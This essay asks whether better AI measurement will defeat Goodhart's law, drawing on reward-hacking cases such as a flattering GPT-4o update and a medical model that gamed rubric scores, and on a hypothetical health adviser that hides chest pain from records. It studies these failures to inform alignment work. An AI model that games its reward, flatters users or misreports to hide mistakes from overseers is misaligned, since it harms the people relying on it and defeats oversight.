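# Will better measurement by AI make hard-to-measure goals measurable?

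## What makes something hard to measure?

Developers improve AI systems largely by scoring what the systems do and adjusting them to raise the scores. This works best where a reliable score is easy to get, as in a game of chess or a program that either passes its tests or fails them. Much of what people want from AI, such as sound medical advice, has no such score. Writers on AI safety therefore worry that AI will become very good at whatever people can score and will neglect or damage the rest. A common reply is that the problem should shrink with time, because more capable AI will also be better at measuring. Whether this is true seems to depend on why a given thing is hard to measure.

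### Training on a score

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a number called the reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat can turn the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70 and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the choices that brought reward become more frequent, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and keeps it off when the room is warm. The thermostat's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it senses. Researchers also use "policy" to refer to the whole AI system being trained.

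A language model learns in much the same way, with a question in place of the room temperature and a written answer in place of the switch. Training looks for the policy that maximizes E[r(x, y)], where x is a question, y is the policy's answer, r is the reward for that answer and E is the average over many questions and answers. For a mathematics problem, a program can compute r by comparing the answer with a key. An essay or a piece of advice has no key, so developers usually have a second AI model, called a judge, produce the reward. Some judges have learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, while others check the answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.

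E[r(x, y)] reflects what the developers want only through r. The target is what they actually want, such as a patient's health over the next ten years, and the proxy is the quantity they score in its place. An optimizer is any person, firm or AI system that searches for ways to raise a score, and optimization pressure is how hard and how widely it searches. Reinforcement learning applies a lot of pressure. Lambert describes a pattern in which the reward keeps rising throughout training, while the quality of the answers on a separate test improves, peaks and then declines. The model has become better at earning the proxy, even on new questions, and the fault lies in the proxy. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Developers can limit the damage by subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting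 point, but Lambert does not think that training on human preferences can ever remove the damage entirely.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now means that any measure tends to stop tracking its target when it is optimized, and theorists distinguish four kinds of it. In a well-known AI case from April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. When one user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model responded with admiration. According to Lambert, data on which answers people prefer can give too much weight to a supportive tone and too little to accuracy.

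If training needs a score, AI should advance fastest on tasks that can be scored well. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes the rule of thumb that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei considers conditions favorable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the check correlates tightly with quality and can rank solutions from worse to better. Wei calls tight correlation "low noise", but both noise and distortion can weaken the correlation. In the strict sense, noise is random error, which averages out over many observations. Distortion is a mismatch between what a measure rewards and what people want, and collecting more of the same observations doesn't remove it.

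Recent evidence fits the rule fairly well. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found a clear speed-up that roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. The evaluation group METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes two of the results. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both are measuring tasks, so the results are some evidence against expecting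 AI to take over the measuring soon. Still, a gap at one date is compatible with fast progress on both easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks.

### Christiano's argument

The best-known statement of the worry is Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), a LessWrong post by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment. Someone who wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants requires understanding the question, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach a goal when progress can be measured quickly, but it does little for other goals.

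Christiano then pairs goals that sound alike but differ in how easy they are to score. Reducing reported crimes is easier to score than preventing crime, and raising someone's reported life satisfaction is easier to score than helping them live a good life. Institutions already tend to pursue the reported versions. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for ones that raise the score.

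People would try to use this power by building proxies for what they care about. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and raise the public's sense of security. Early on, better policing would do both. Eventually, in Christiano's scenario, it becomes easier to hide the force's failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens. For a while people notice such problems and fix them by improving the proxy or forbidding a particular abuse. But the system keeps growing more complex, and at some point the fixes are too difficult for human reasoning to work out. Finding them then takes trial and error, which needs its own score, and that score is another easily measured goal (a 2021 story by Christiano focuses on this stage). There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a time and there would be respectable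 arguments that all was well.

This forecast assumes that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. Christiano wrote in the comments that the median outcome was a solution good enough to avoid catastrophe. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) points out that the post doesn't settle how likely society is to get stuck in such a state, or how bad the state would be. Clarke suggests competition as one reason society might get stuck. A police chief may see that a crime statistic has become unreliable, but dropping the software that keeps it low would raise reported crime and could end the chief's career.

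Carl Shulman replied to Christiano that the intermediate stage seems unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and would largely reverse harms such as manipulation by click-maximizing software. This objection addresses the weakest step in Christiano's argument. In his story, patching fails because it eventually requires more than human reasoning can manage, but AI may be able to help. Much then depends on whether people can trust that AI.

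### Four sources of difficulty

Suppose a company offers an AI health adviser that millions of people consult about their symptoms. It suggests diagnoses, recommends tests and treatments, and keeps a record of every case. The goal is for users to be well looked after for years, but the developers need a number they can train on now. At least four obstacles make a good number hard to get: cost, delay, concealment and an unsettled concept.

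Finding out whether a diagnosis was correct is hard because it is expensive. Specialists can usually settle the question with enough tests and time, but not for every answer in a training run. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a paper on training medical models, notes that mathematics and software offer relatively cheap checks that a machine can repeat, whereas involving experts in every medical case is costly and hard to scale. Developers therefore use an AI judge with a rubric.

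*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with rubric scores as the reward. A judge decided which criteria each medical answer met. The reward was the sum of those criteria's weights, including negative weights for faults, divided by the total of the positive weights. After training, the model's score on rubrics of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that practicing physicians had written, and that the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One was to avoid burying the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

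A large part of the trouble was that the reward added up points from separate criteria. A reminder to drink water could add as many points as a correct decision about how urgent the case was, and it is far easier to write. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to see how the reward changed. Naming a concrete medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then revised the reward so that criteria counted only as complete groups and certain failures cancelled a group's credit. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. An AI model applied the physicians' criteria, so that score is a proxy too. But AI judges from two model families, looking at the medical answers without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model.

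Ten-year survival is hard to measure because the result takes ten years to arrive. Counting the survivors is easy after that, and hardly anyone will dispute the count. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which is quick to propose but takes years to test. Money does not help much, because even if the developers paid for the best registry, they would get the figures long after they had replaced the model.

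Something can also be hard to measure because someone has an interest in concealing it. Imagine that a patient mentions chest pain, the adviser overlooks it, and the record of the conversation later omits it. Whether the record is honest has a definite answer, which was easy to see on the day. The company might gain from the omission if it fears a lawsuit. The adviser's training might also favor omissions if the records feed into its reward. Christiano's police force, with its suppressed complaints, has the same problem. A person or system with something to hide can respond to a better audit by hiding it better, whereas an expensive test doesn't become more expensive when someone tries to get around it. Wei's conditions concern cost, delay and agreement about what is good, but don't cover adversaries.

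It can also be hard to say whether a patient was well served. Suppose an eighty-year-old woman with a slow cancer talks to the adviser, declines treatment, and has two comfortable years when she might have had four hard ones. Her children, or her doctors, could read every test result and every word of the conversations and still disagree about whether the adviser did right by her. The meaning of "well served" is unsettled, and it is not obvious what further observation would settle it. Christiano's "good life" raises the same difficulty.

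Whether a diagnosis is correct, a patient survives or a record is honest can be hard to measure, but each question has a definite answer. That answer may be expensive or slow to find, or somebody may be hiding it. Whether the patient was well served may be unmeasurable in principle, meaning that no amount of observation would reveal a definite answer. A goal such as "good health advice" involves all of these questions, so people can easily mistake a dispute about what a patient should have wanted for a shortage of data, or a shortage of data for a deep dispute about values.

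The optimistic argument is that sufficiently capable AI will measure everything that is merely hard to measure, by making expert checks cheap, predicting slow outcomes early and detecting concealment. Only goals that are unmeasurable in principle would then be at risk of neglect. The proxy objection is that any score, however sophisticated, remains a stand-in for the target, and a strong optimizer can exploit any remaining difference between the two. Progress in AI strengthens the optimizer as well as the measurement, so better measurement need not make the score safe to optimize.

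## Why might capable AI measure what people cannot?

On the optimistic view, people find many things hard to measure because they lack skill, labor or time, and sufficiently capable AI could supply all of these. A full version of the argument needs five premises:

1. A question with a definite answer is about some fact, and facts leave traces.
2. A better modeller can infer more from the same traces.
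3. Capable AI makes expert checking cheap.
4. Results that arrive late can still correct the scores that developers used earlier.
5. Developers have every incentive to improve their scores.

If all five are true, the optimistic conclusion follows.

Suppose a user is having a heart attack, and the health adviser overlooks the chest pain and leaves it out of the record. The omission changes only that record. That night a hospital may admit the user, a blood test may show heart damage, and a pharmacy may start dispensing new drugs. Anyone hiding the mistake would have to make all these records consistent, because an auditor could detect it from a single inconsistency. Human auditors might read fifty cases a month. An AI auditor could compare every conversation with every later admission, and might find patterns too faint for people to notice, such as the adviser handling "tightness" in the chest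 less carefully than "pain". Years later, survival figures would show which early signs had been worth rewarding, and the developers could correct the score. They would have a commercial reason to do so, since an adviser that harms its users is bad for business even if it scores well.

The first and last premises seem too strong. Some definite facts leave no trace that anyone could find, such as what a user who died alone at home felt the evening before. Developers mainly have reason to fix errors that customers, courts or regulators will notice, and they may be content with a flattering score that everyone believes. The argument still works with weaker versions of both premises, but its conclusion then covers much, but not all, of what is merely hard to measure. Experiments with AI judges bear on the third premise, and the fourth depends on how well forecasts can substitute for results that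 are years away.

### Early supporters

Several readers made parts of this argument in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post. One expected even the gradual kind of failure to be solved by default. This reader wrote that the forecast seemed to assume human reasoning would not improve, although people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it. Another thought that the bias towards easily measured goals was a limitation of current machine learning, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness, but thought that overcoming it would in some sense require solving alignment.

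Carl Shulman replied that people would immediately use fairly well-aligned AI to reverse harms such as click-maximization. His reply relies mostly on the third and fifth premises. Someone in the same thread objected with a dilemma. A system that is only somewhat aligned may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment, so they would need solutions they can check. But if they can check such solutions, supervising AI was never very hard. This objection seems a little hasty, because people may be able to check some kinds of work long before they can check every kind, and they could use that work to extend what they can check.

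OpenAI tried an early version of this in 2022 by having people rate how helpful a model's critiques of its own answers were. Larger models wrote better critiques and could use them to improve their answers, which small models could not. OpenAI also asked whether a model that correctly predicts that an answer is flawed can point to the flaw in a way people understand. Cheap expert checking depends on that ability, at least while people make the final decision.

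### Three objections to Christiano's forecast

The LessWrong post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), by the user grue_slinky, raises three objections to Part I of Christiano's post, none of which grue_slinky considers decisive.

The first is historical. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of planning problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a "common-sense" diet. According to grue_slinky, people usually try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it doesn't work, and stop using it there, rarely causing large-scale harm along the way. People went on valuing love, honor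 and justice after algorithms came into use, though someone in 1950 might have feared that they would forget them.

One commenter replied that Christiano's scenario applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, so history offers few precedents. This commenter thought people in that world could still have love, honor, justice and even great lives, but would have little control over the long-term future. Another commenter pointed out that early algorithms only gave advice that people could ignore. A learning system that acts by itself can do harm before anyone checks it, and its mistakes are subtler.

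The diet story supports optimism less than it first appears to. Dantzig could correct the program because he already knew that 500 gallons of vinegar was not a reasonable dinner. The story shows that people fix failures they can see, so it is a poor guide to cases like the health adviser's, where a bad answer may look very much like a good one.

The second objection is that by the end of 2019 there was no particular sign of Christiano's scenario, although machine learning was already in wide use. One commenter answered that AI still had very little economic impact, and that worries about biased classifiers were a sign, since nobody can measure whether a classifier is fair. Another gave social media as an example, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that systems trained to maximize clicks change their users to make them more predictable.

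Facebook's changes to how it ranks posts give some support to both sides. In 2014 it changed its ranking to demote clickbait, according to Fortune (2016). In 2015 it began to consider how long people spent reading an article in their feed, even if they didn't "like" it or comment on it. Early in 2016 it used the time people spent with particular stories to work out which kinds of links were valuable to them, and that August it announced a change very similar to the one in 2014. The company had reasons to improve its measures and did so repeatedly, as the fifth premise predicts, but after two years it was still working on the same problem.

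The signs are clearer now than they were in 2019. Training raised a proxy at the target's expense in both the flattering version of GPT-4o and the medical model that learned to collect rubric points. But users noticed the flattery within days and OpenAI withdrew the update, and the researchers who trained the medical model found its faults. These cases show that the early stage of Christiano's story, when people can still notice and fix a bad proxy, is real, but they are not evidence that people will lose that ability.

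In the third objection, grue_slinky asks why anyone should single out ease of measurement, since deep learning also seemed to need huge datasets and to be poor at learning about causes. For example, a country's GDP is easy to measure but provides at most a few hundred data points, so one might equally predict that AI would advance microeconomics and neglect macroeconomics. A commenter replied that deep learning would probably overcome the other limits in time, and that the difficulty of getting AI to do what people mean rather than what they measure seemed most likely to remain.

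This reply assumes what the optimists dispute, since they expect progress to solve the measurement problem as well as the others. The proxy objection gives a better reason to treat measurement separately: a flaw in a score can get worse as a system becomes more capable, while a shortage of data does not. The optimists may still be right if measurement improves faster than systems' ability to find its flaws, but past progress on other limits isn't enough to show that it will.

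### When more information helps

The optimistic argument also has some well-established theory behind it. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information, which he called experiments. An experiment produces a signal whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world, θ. Suppose one experiment produces a signal a, and another a signal b. The second is a garbled version of the first if

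P(b | θ) = Σₐ g(b | a) P(a | θ),

where the sum runs over the possible values of a, and the probabilities g(b | a) do not depend on θ. In other words, someone who knows a could produce b by rolling dice, without learning anything more about the world. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and goals, can do at least as well on average with a as with b. One half of the proof is easy. A person who has a can always roll the dice, get b, and do whatever they would have done with b. Throwing a signal away is one way to garble it, so an extra signal never hurts a decision-maker who uses it well.

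Suppose 100 users tell the health adviser about chest pain, and 10 of them need a hospital. A needless hospital visit does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 20. A doctor who knows nothing else should send everyone, because that does 90 units of harm and sending nobody does 200. Now suppose the doctor also gets the adviser's summary of each conversation. The summaries raise an alarm for 9 of the 10 emergencies and for 9 of the other 90 users. If the doctor sends only those 18 people, there are 9 needless visits and one missed emergency, and the harm falls to 29 units.

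Suppose training then rewards the adviser for causing few hospital visits, and the adviser learns to play down the pain in 5 of the 9 emergencies that used to raise an alarm. A doctor who still trusts the summaries now misses 6 emergencies and has a total loss of 129, which is worse than having no summaries. A doctor who knows about the omissions should go back to sending everyone, for a loss of 90. This is no worse than having no summaries, as Blackwell's theorem requires, but the summaries no longer help. The theorem compares signals with fixed probabilities, so it doesn't cover a signal that somebody alters because of how the doctor uses it.

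A related result comes from the economist Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), which concerns an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries. The employer sees a result x, which depends on effort and luck, and may also see a second signal y. If the employer cares only about average profit and the worker dislikes risk, the best pay scheme s satisfies

1/u′(s(x, y)) = λ + μ · fₑ(x, y | e) / f(x, y | e).

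Here e is the worker's effort, u′ is the value to the worker of a little more pay, f is the probability of seeing x and y together, fₑ is the rate at which that probability rises with effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. Because extra pay matters less to a worker who already has a lot, the left side rises with pay. The worker therefore earns more when x and y are what one would expect from greater effort. The second signal, y, drops out of the formula only if the ratio on the right depends on x alone, which means y adds no information about effort once the employer knows x. Otherwise the employer can use y to make both sides better off, a result known as Holmström's informativeness principle.

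A signal can be useful in this way even if the worker can't influence it. A clinic doesn't control how ill its patients are when they arrive, but a 90% survival rate is much better evidence of good care if they were very ill. An AI system that estimated each patient's initial risk more accurately would make survival a fairer score. However, Holmström's model assumes that the worker can affect the two signals only by working harder. If a clinic can also raise its pay by recording its patients as sicker than they are, the formula no longer describes its choices.

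Both results are about how to use a signal, and they give good reason to expect that better measurement will improve decisions such as which patients to send to a hospital. Training is a harder case, because a model trained by reinforcement learning will learn to alter the signal if doing so raises the reward.

### A computer-checked proof of 15,000 pages

Optimists can point to a recent success in mathematics. A mathematical group describes symmetry. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and doing one after another always has the same effect as one of the 24. Mathematicians can break every finite group down into finite simple groups, much as chemists can break substances down into elements. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists them all: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ members.

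The theorem is fairly short to state, but Scientific American put its proof at some 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Other estimates are closer to 10,000 pages. According to Han (2026), in the Chinese newspaper article *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, differences in the authors' notation, definitions and background assumptions made a complete check by people almost impossible. One important gap stayed open for more than 20 years, until mathematicians filled it with a two-volume work of 1,220 pages. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, use the history of the classification to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. The proof's correctness was hard to measure, though not impossible, because no referee could read everything.

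On October 26, 2026, Axiom Math released a complete version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing definitions and proofs so precisely that a computer can check each step. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of code, almost 2,900 for each page of the original. Nobody has to read all of them, because Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules of logic, checked every step.

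The check also found problems in the published arguments that people had missed. Most were minor, such as typographical errors or missing assumptions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an issue in a published argument for the theorem, which they avoided by proving the theorem another way.

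AI has also sped up formalization. Han reports that 15 people took six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, one major part of the classification. A team based at Tsinghua University used AI to formalize that theorem and three others in about seven months of 2026. In early September, team member Zhou Yuan still considered a complete formal check of the classification a huge distance away. Axiom released one less than eight weeks later. Nine days after that, it released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. The premise that AI greatly reduces the work of expert checking is plainly true, at least in this field.

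### Would this work for the health adviser?

The kernel can replace thousands of hours of refereeing because the target has an exact statement. People still have to check that the code states the theorem they mean, and the Tsinghua team listed faithfulness to the original papers as one of its main difficulties. But to confirm that the final theorem is true, they only need to check its statement and the definitions the statement uses. A strange definition in the middle of the proof does no harm if the kernel accepts everything that follows from it.

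All the evidence is also in the code, so the kernel can check a proof without collecting outside data or waiting years for an outcome. It is very hard to fool. A persuasive style, a long list of true but irrelevant remarks or a million more attempts will not make a false step valid. Unless the kernel has a bug or an assumption slips in unnoticed, whatever it accepts is a proof. Axiom could therefore let its agents search as hard as they liked for something the kernel would accept, whereas few other scores would stay reliable under that much optimization.

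Some parts of the health adviser's work come close to this. A program can check whether a dose is within the limits for a patient's weight, or whether two drugs are on an agreed list of dangerous combinations. The honesty of a record might become nearly as easy to check if an independent body kept the original conversation where neither the company nor the adviser could change it. AI could then compare millions of records with what users had typed. But most of the gain would come from the protected copy, and AI would make it practical to use.

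A diagnosis is harder to check, because the evidence is in the patient's body, and someone has to take blood or do a scan to get it. AI can make reading a scan very cheap and can suggest which test would be most informative, but it does much less to lower the cost of the test itself. An AI judge that sees only the text of an answer has to estimate what the test would show, and the rubric experiment showed how far training can push such an estimate from what physicians want. Measuring ten-year survival still takes ten years, however good the model is. To judge whether the eighty-year-old woman who declined treatment was well served, a checker would first need an exact statement of what that means for her.

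## Which kinds of Goodhart's law shrink as measurement improves?

A more capable AI judge will score the health adviser's answers more accurately, but some error will remain, and how much it matters depends on its source. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimization can break the link between a target G and a proxy M: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur at once. More precise scores greatly reduce regressional Goodhart, but experiments and independent records do more than precision to reduce the causal and adversarial kinds.

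### Regressional: the best score is partly luck

Suppose the adviser drafts many answers to a question and sends the one the judge scores highest. The score M is the answer's true quality G plus an error. An answer may score highest because it is very good or because the judge overrated it, so selecting for high scores also selects for overrating. *Goodhart's Curse* compares this with the winner's curse in auctions. If every bidder bids an unbiased estimate of an item's value, the winner has probably overestimated it.

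The size of the effect is easy to work out if G and the error are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. The trick is to find a number k that makes G − kM uncorrelated with M. Since Cov(G, M) = Var(G) and Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(error),

Cov(G − kM, M) = Var(G) − k · (Var(G) + Var(error)).

This is zero when k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)). In this model, uncorrelated quantities are also independent, so the average of G − kM is zero whatever the score is. Therefore

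E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

If the error has the same standard deviation as G, the factor is 0.5, and an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. Halving the error's standard deviation cuts its variance to a quarter, which raises the factor to 1/1.25 = 0.8. An answer that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 1.6.

Error of this sort reduces the gain from search, but drafting more answers always raises the average quality of the one picked. If a perfect judge would pick an answer of quality q from a large batch, a judge with a factor of 0.5 would pick one with an average quality of about 0.71q, and a judge with a factor of 0.8 would pick one averaging about 0.89q. The multiplier is the square root of the factor.

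Averaging the scores of four judges with independent errors would also halve the standard deviation. Asking one judge four times reduces only its random noise. If the judge overrates answers with a confident tone, that distortion will affect all four scores. Reducing it requires a judge with different faults or a better knowledge of medicine.

Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental kind and say it "cannot be avoided", because any inexact measure diverges from the target at the extremes. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is just the ordinary result of an imperfect correlation, and that people usually mean something more surprising by Goodhart's law. The objection seems right for normally distributed errors. An optimist could concede that some regressional error will always remain, because better measurement makes it steadily less important.

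### Rare but very large errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but not under some others. In a power law with exponent 2, for example, the chance of an error larger than x is (s/x)², where s sets the scale, so an error ten times as large is only a hundred times as rare.

Suppose the adviser drafts n answers whose true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. About n · (s/x)² of them will have an error larger than x. That number is 1 when x = s√n, so the largest error is roughly s√n. The best true quality grows much more slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n). With s = 0.1 and 100 answers, the largest error is about 1 and the best quality about 3, so the judge is still useful. With 10,000 answers, the largest error is about 10 and the best quality about 4.3. The two are equal at around 1,500 answers. Well beyond that point, the top-scoring answer is usually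 an ordinary one with a very large error, so the search gains almost nothing.

Now suppose a better judge cuts s by a factor of 100, to 0.001. It then takes 10,000 times as many drafts for the largest error to reach any given size. The largest error overtakes the best quality at about 35 million drafts, roughly 24,000 times as many as before. The factor exceeds 10,000 because the best quality also rises a little with more drafts. This increase supports the optimistic argument, but the limit is still finite and the optimizer may reach it. The calculation also assumes that the adviser drafts answers at random, whereas training steers towards whatever scored well before and may find large errors much sooner.

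With an exponent of 2, the error has infinite variance, so this example falls just outside the theorems El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They study slightly thinner power-law tails and ask whether M and G stay correlated among the highest-scoring candidates. The correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly when the errors are normal, but can become negative when they follow a power law.

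The reason is a peculiarity of power laws: the larger an error is known to be, the further it is likely to exceed that size. Take a target that lies between 0 and 1 and consider only candidates that score at least m, for an m well above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that those with true quality g have an average score of

m + (m − g)/(β − 2),

where β is the exponent of the error's density (one more than the exponent in the example above). With β = 3.5 and m = 2, perfect candidates average 2.67 and worthless ones average 3.33. A worthless candidate needed a bigger error to get into this group at all, and bigger errors overshoot by more. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the selected candidates first rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to what a random choice would have given.

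El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective one can be. If the overall correlation between proxy and target is ρ, choosing less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that minimum is about half the candidates, and with 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule marks the point where higher scores stop favoring better candidates, which comes well before the errors overwhelm the target. Even so, a measure that most people would call excellent may not be good enough to optimize hard.

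Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible results by what happens to the target as the score rises without limit:

- No Goodhart: the proxy stays informative among top scorers, and the target approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation among top scorers fades to zero, but the target still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the target's average stays below some level short of its maximum.
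- Strong: the target's average falls to its minimum.

Normally distributed errors that vary less than the target produce the benign case, even if they are correlated with the target. The regression factor is then (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the target, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. Independent heavy-tailed errors with a thin-tailed target produce the weak case. The strong case requires errors that depend on the target. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, errors tend to be largest where the target is smallest, and the average target among candidates scoring above m is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is now the scale of the error and b is the exponent of its tail. At m = 10η, this average is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. The thinner tail gives the lower average here because the effect of large errors depends on which answers they occur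 on, as well as how often they occur.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the target has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the correlation between the measure and the target among top scorers approaches 1. This might apply to a search for scientific ideas, where a few are worth thousands of times more than the rest. It seems less likely to apply to health advice, because the best possible answer to a question about a cough is not thousands of times better than a good one, while an error in the judge could be very large.

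In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for extreme scores from reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They also proved that with light-tailed error, loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting model can raise true quality without limit. With heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards despite the penalty while being no better than the starting model. The test results are reassuring about the models they searched, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that without a mathematical description of the errors, nobody can distinguish harmless ones from those that make a measure fail under strong optimization.

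### Extremal: leaving familiar territory

In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to answers for which the proxy no longer tracks the target as it did in ordinary cases. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. The model behind the proxy may be too simple, like a straight line that fits only a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship between proxy and target may change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

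A judge for the health adviser might learn from answers of 50 to 300 words. Longer answers in that range may usually be better, because the adviser asks about more symptoms. But the data include no answers of 3,000 words, where the advice to see a doctor is easy to miss. Similarly, users who feel reassured have often had their questions answered well, but an adviser that takes reassurance far enough will reassure users who are having a heart attack. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the decline in quality late in training to shifts like these.

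*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the worst of three answers gets the highest reward. The answers have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on an irrelevant feature. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the irrelevant score, which comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

Suppose the model gives these answers 45%, 54% and 1% of the time before training. Average acceptability is then 0.73, and the reward looks sensible because it favors the better of the two common answers. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales, where r is the reward and a smaller λ means more optimization pressure. At λ = 0.02, the model gives the best answer 94% of the time, and average acceptability rises to 0.87. As λ approaches zero, the probability of the worst answer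 approaches 1 and average acceptability falls to 0.4. A developer who tested only down to λ = 0.02 would conclude that the reward worked well.

Improving the measure slightly, by raising the weight on acceptability from 0.6 to 0.62, gives the best answer the highest score again. But how good the measure needs to be depends on which answers the optimizer can find. If a wider search turned up another answer with an acceptability of 0.4 and an irrelevant score of 2.0, the weight would have to exceed 0.78.

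Checking the strange answers that optimization produces helps with extremal Goodhart, while measuring ordinary answers more precisely does little. Developers can show experts a sample of what the trained model now writes, correct the judge, train again and repeat. Capable AI should make each round less work, and it may also be better at guessing how a relationship continues beyond the data. However, each round corrects the judge only on the kinds of answers that the previous round produced. This is tolerable when the failure is long-winded advice about a fever, but less so when the first example of a new failure does serious harm.

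### Causal: pushing on the wrong thing

A proxy can predict a target well and still be useless for changing it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. It arises because intervening on a system can change the relationships that made the proxy informative, even if those relationships were understood correctly. For example, someone may know exactly how wind speed varies across a valley, but building enough windmills there will slow the wind.

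Suppose half of the adviser's users are careful about their health and half are not. Of the careful users, 80% go for regular check-ups and 90% live another ten years. Of the careless users, 20% go for check-ups and 70% live another ten years. Suppose also that the check-ups themselves have no effect on survival. Ten-year survival is then 86% among people who have check-ups and 74% among those who don't, and developers who saw the gap might reward the adviser for every check-up it arranges. If the adviser persuaded everyone to go, overall survival would remain at 80%.

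More precise measurement wouldn't help here, because even a billion users and flawless records would only give the developers the 12-point gap to more decimal places. An experiment would help. If the adviser urged a random half of its users to have check-ups, the developers would find that both halves survived equally often. AI can help to design such trials, run many at once and spot effects that differ between groups of patients. It can also use existing records to work out which apparent effects are likely to be real, though this relies on assumptions that only an experiment may be able to test.

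A small trial also may not reveal what happens when millions of people follow the same advice and clinics fill up. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a related problem in a system that recommends content. A user's current taste was a weighted average of their original taste and everything they had watched so far, but the measure underestimated how strongly past viewing changed the user. Across 100,000 possible settings of the system, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction was 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. The simulation is deliberately simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present it as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows how a modest mistake about feedback can lead an otherwise good measure to favor a very bad setting.

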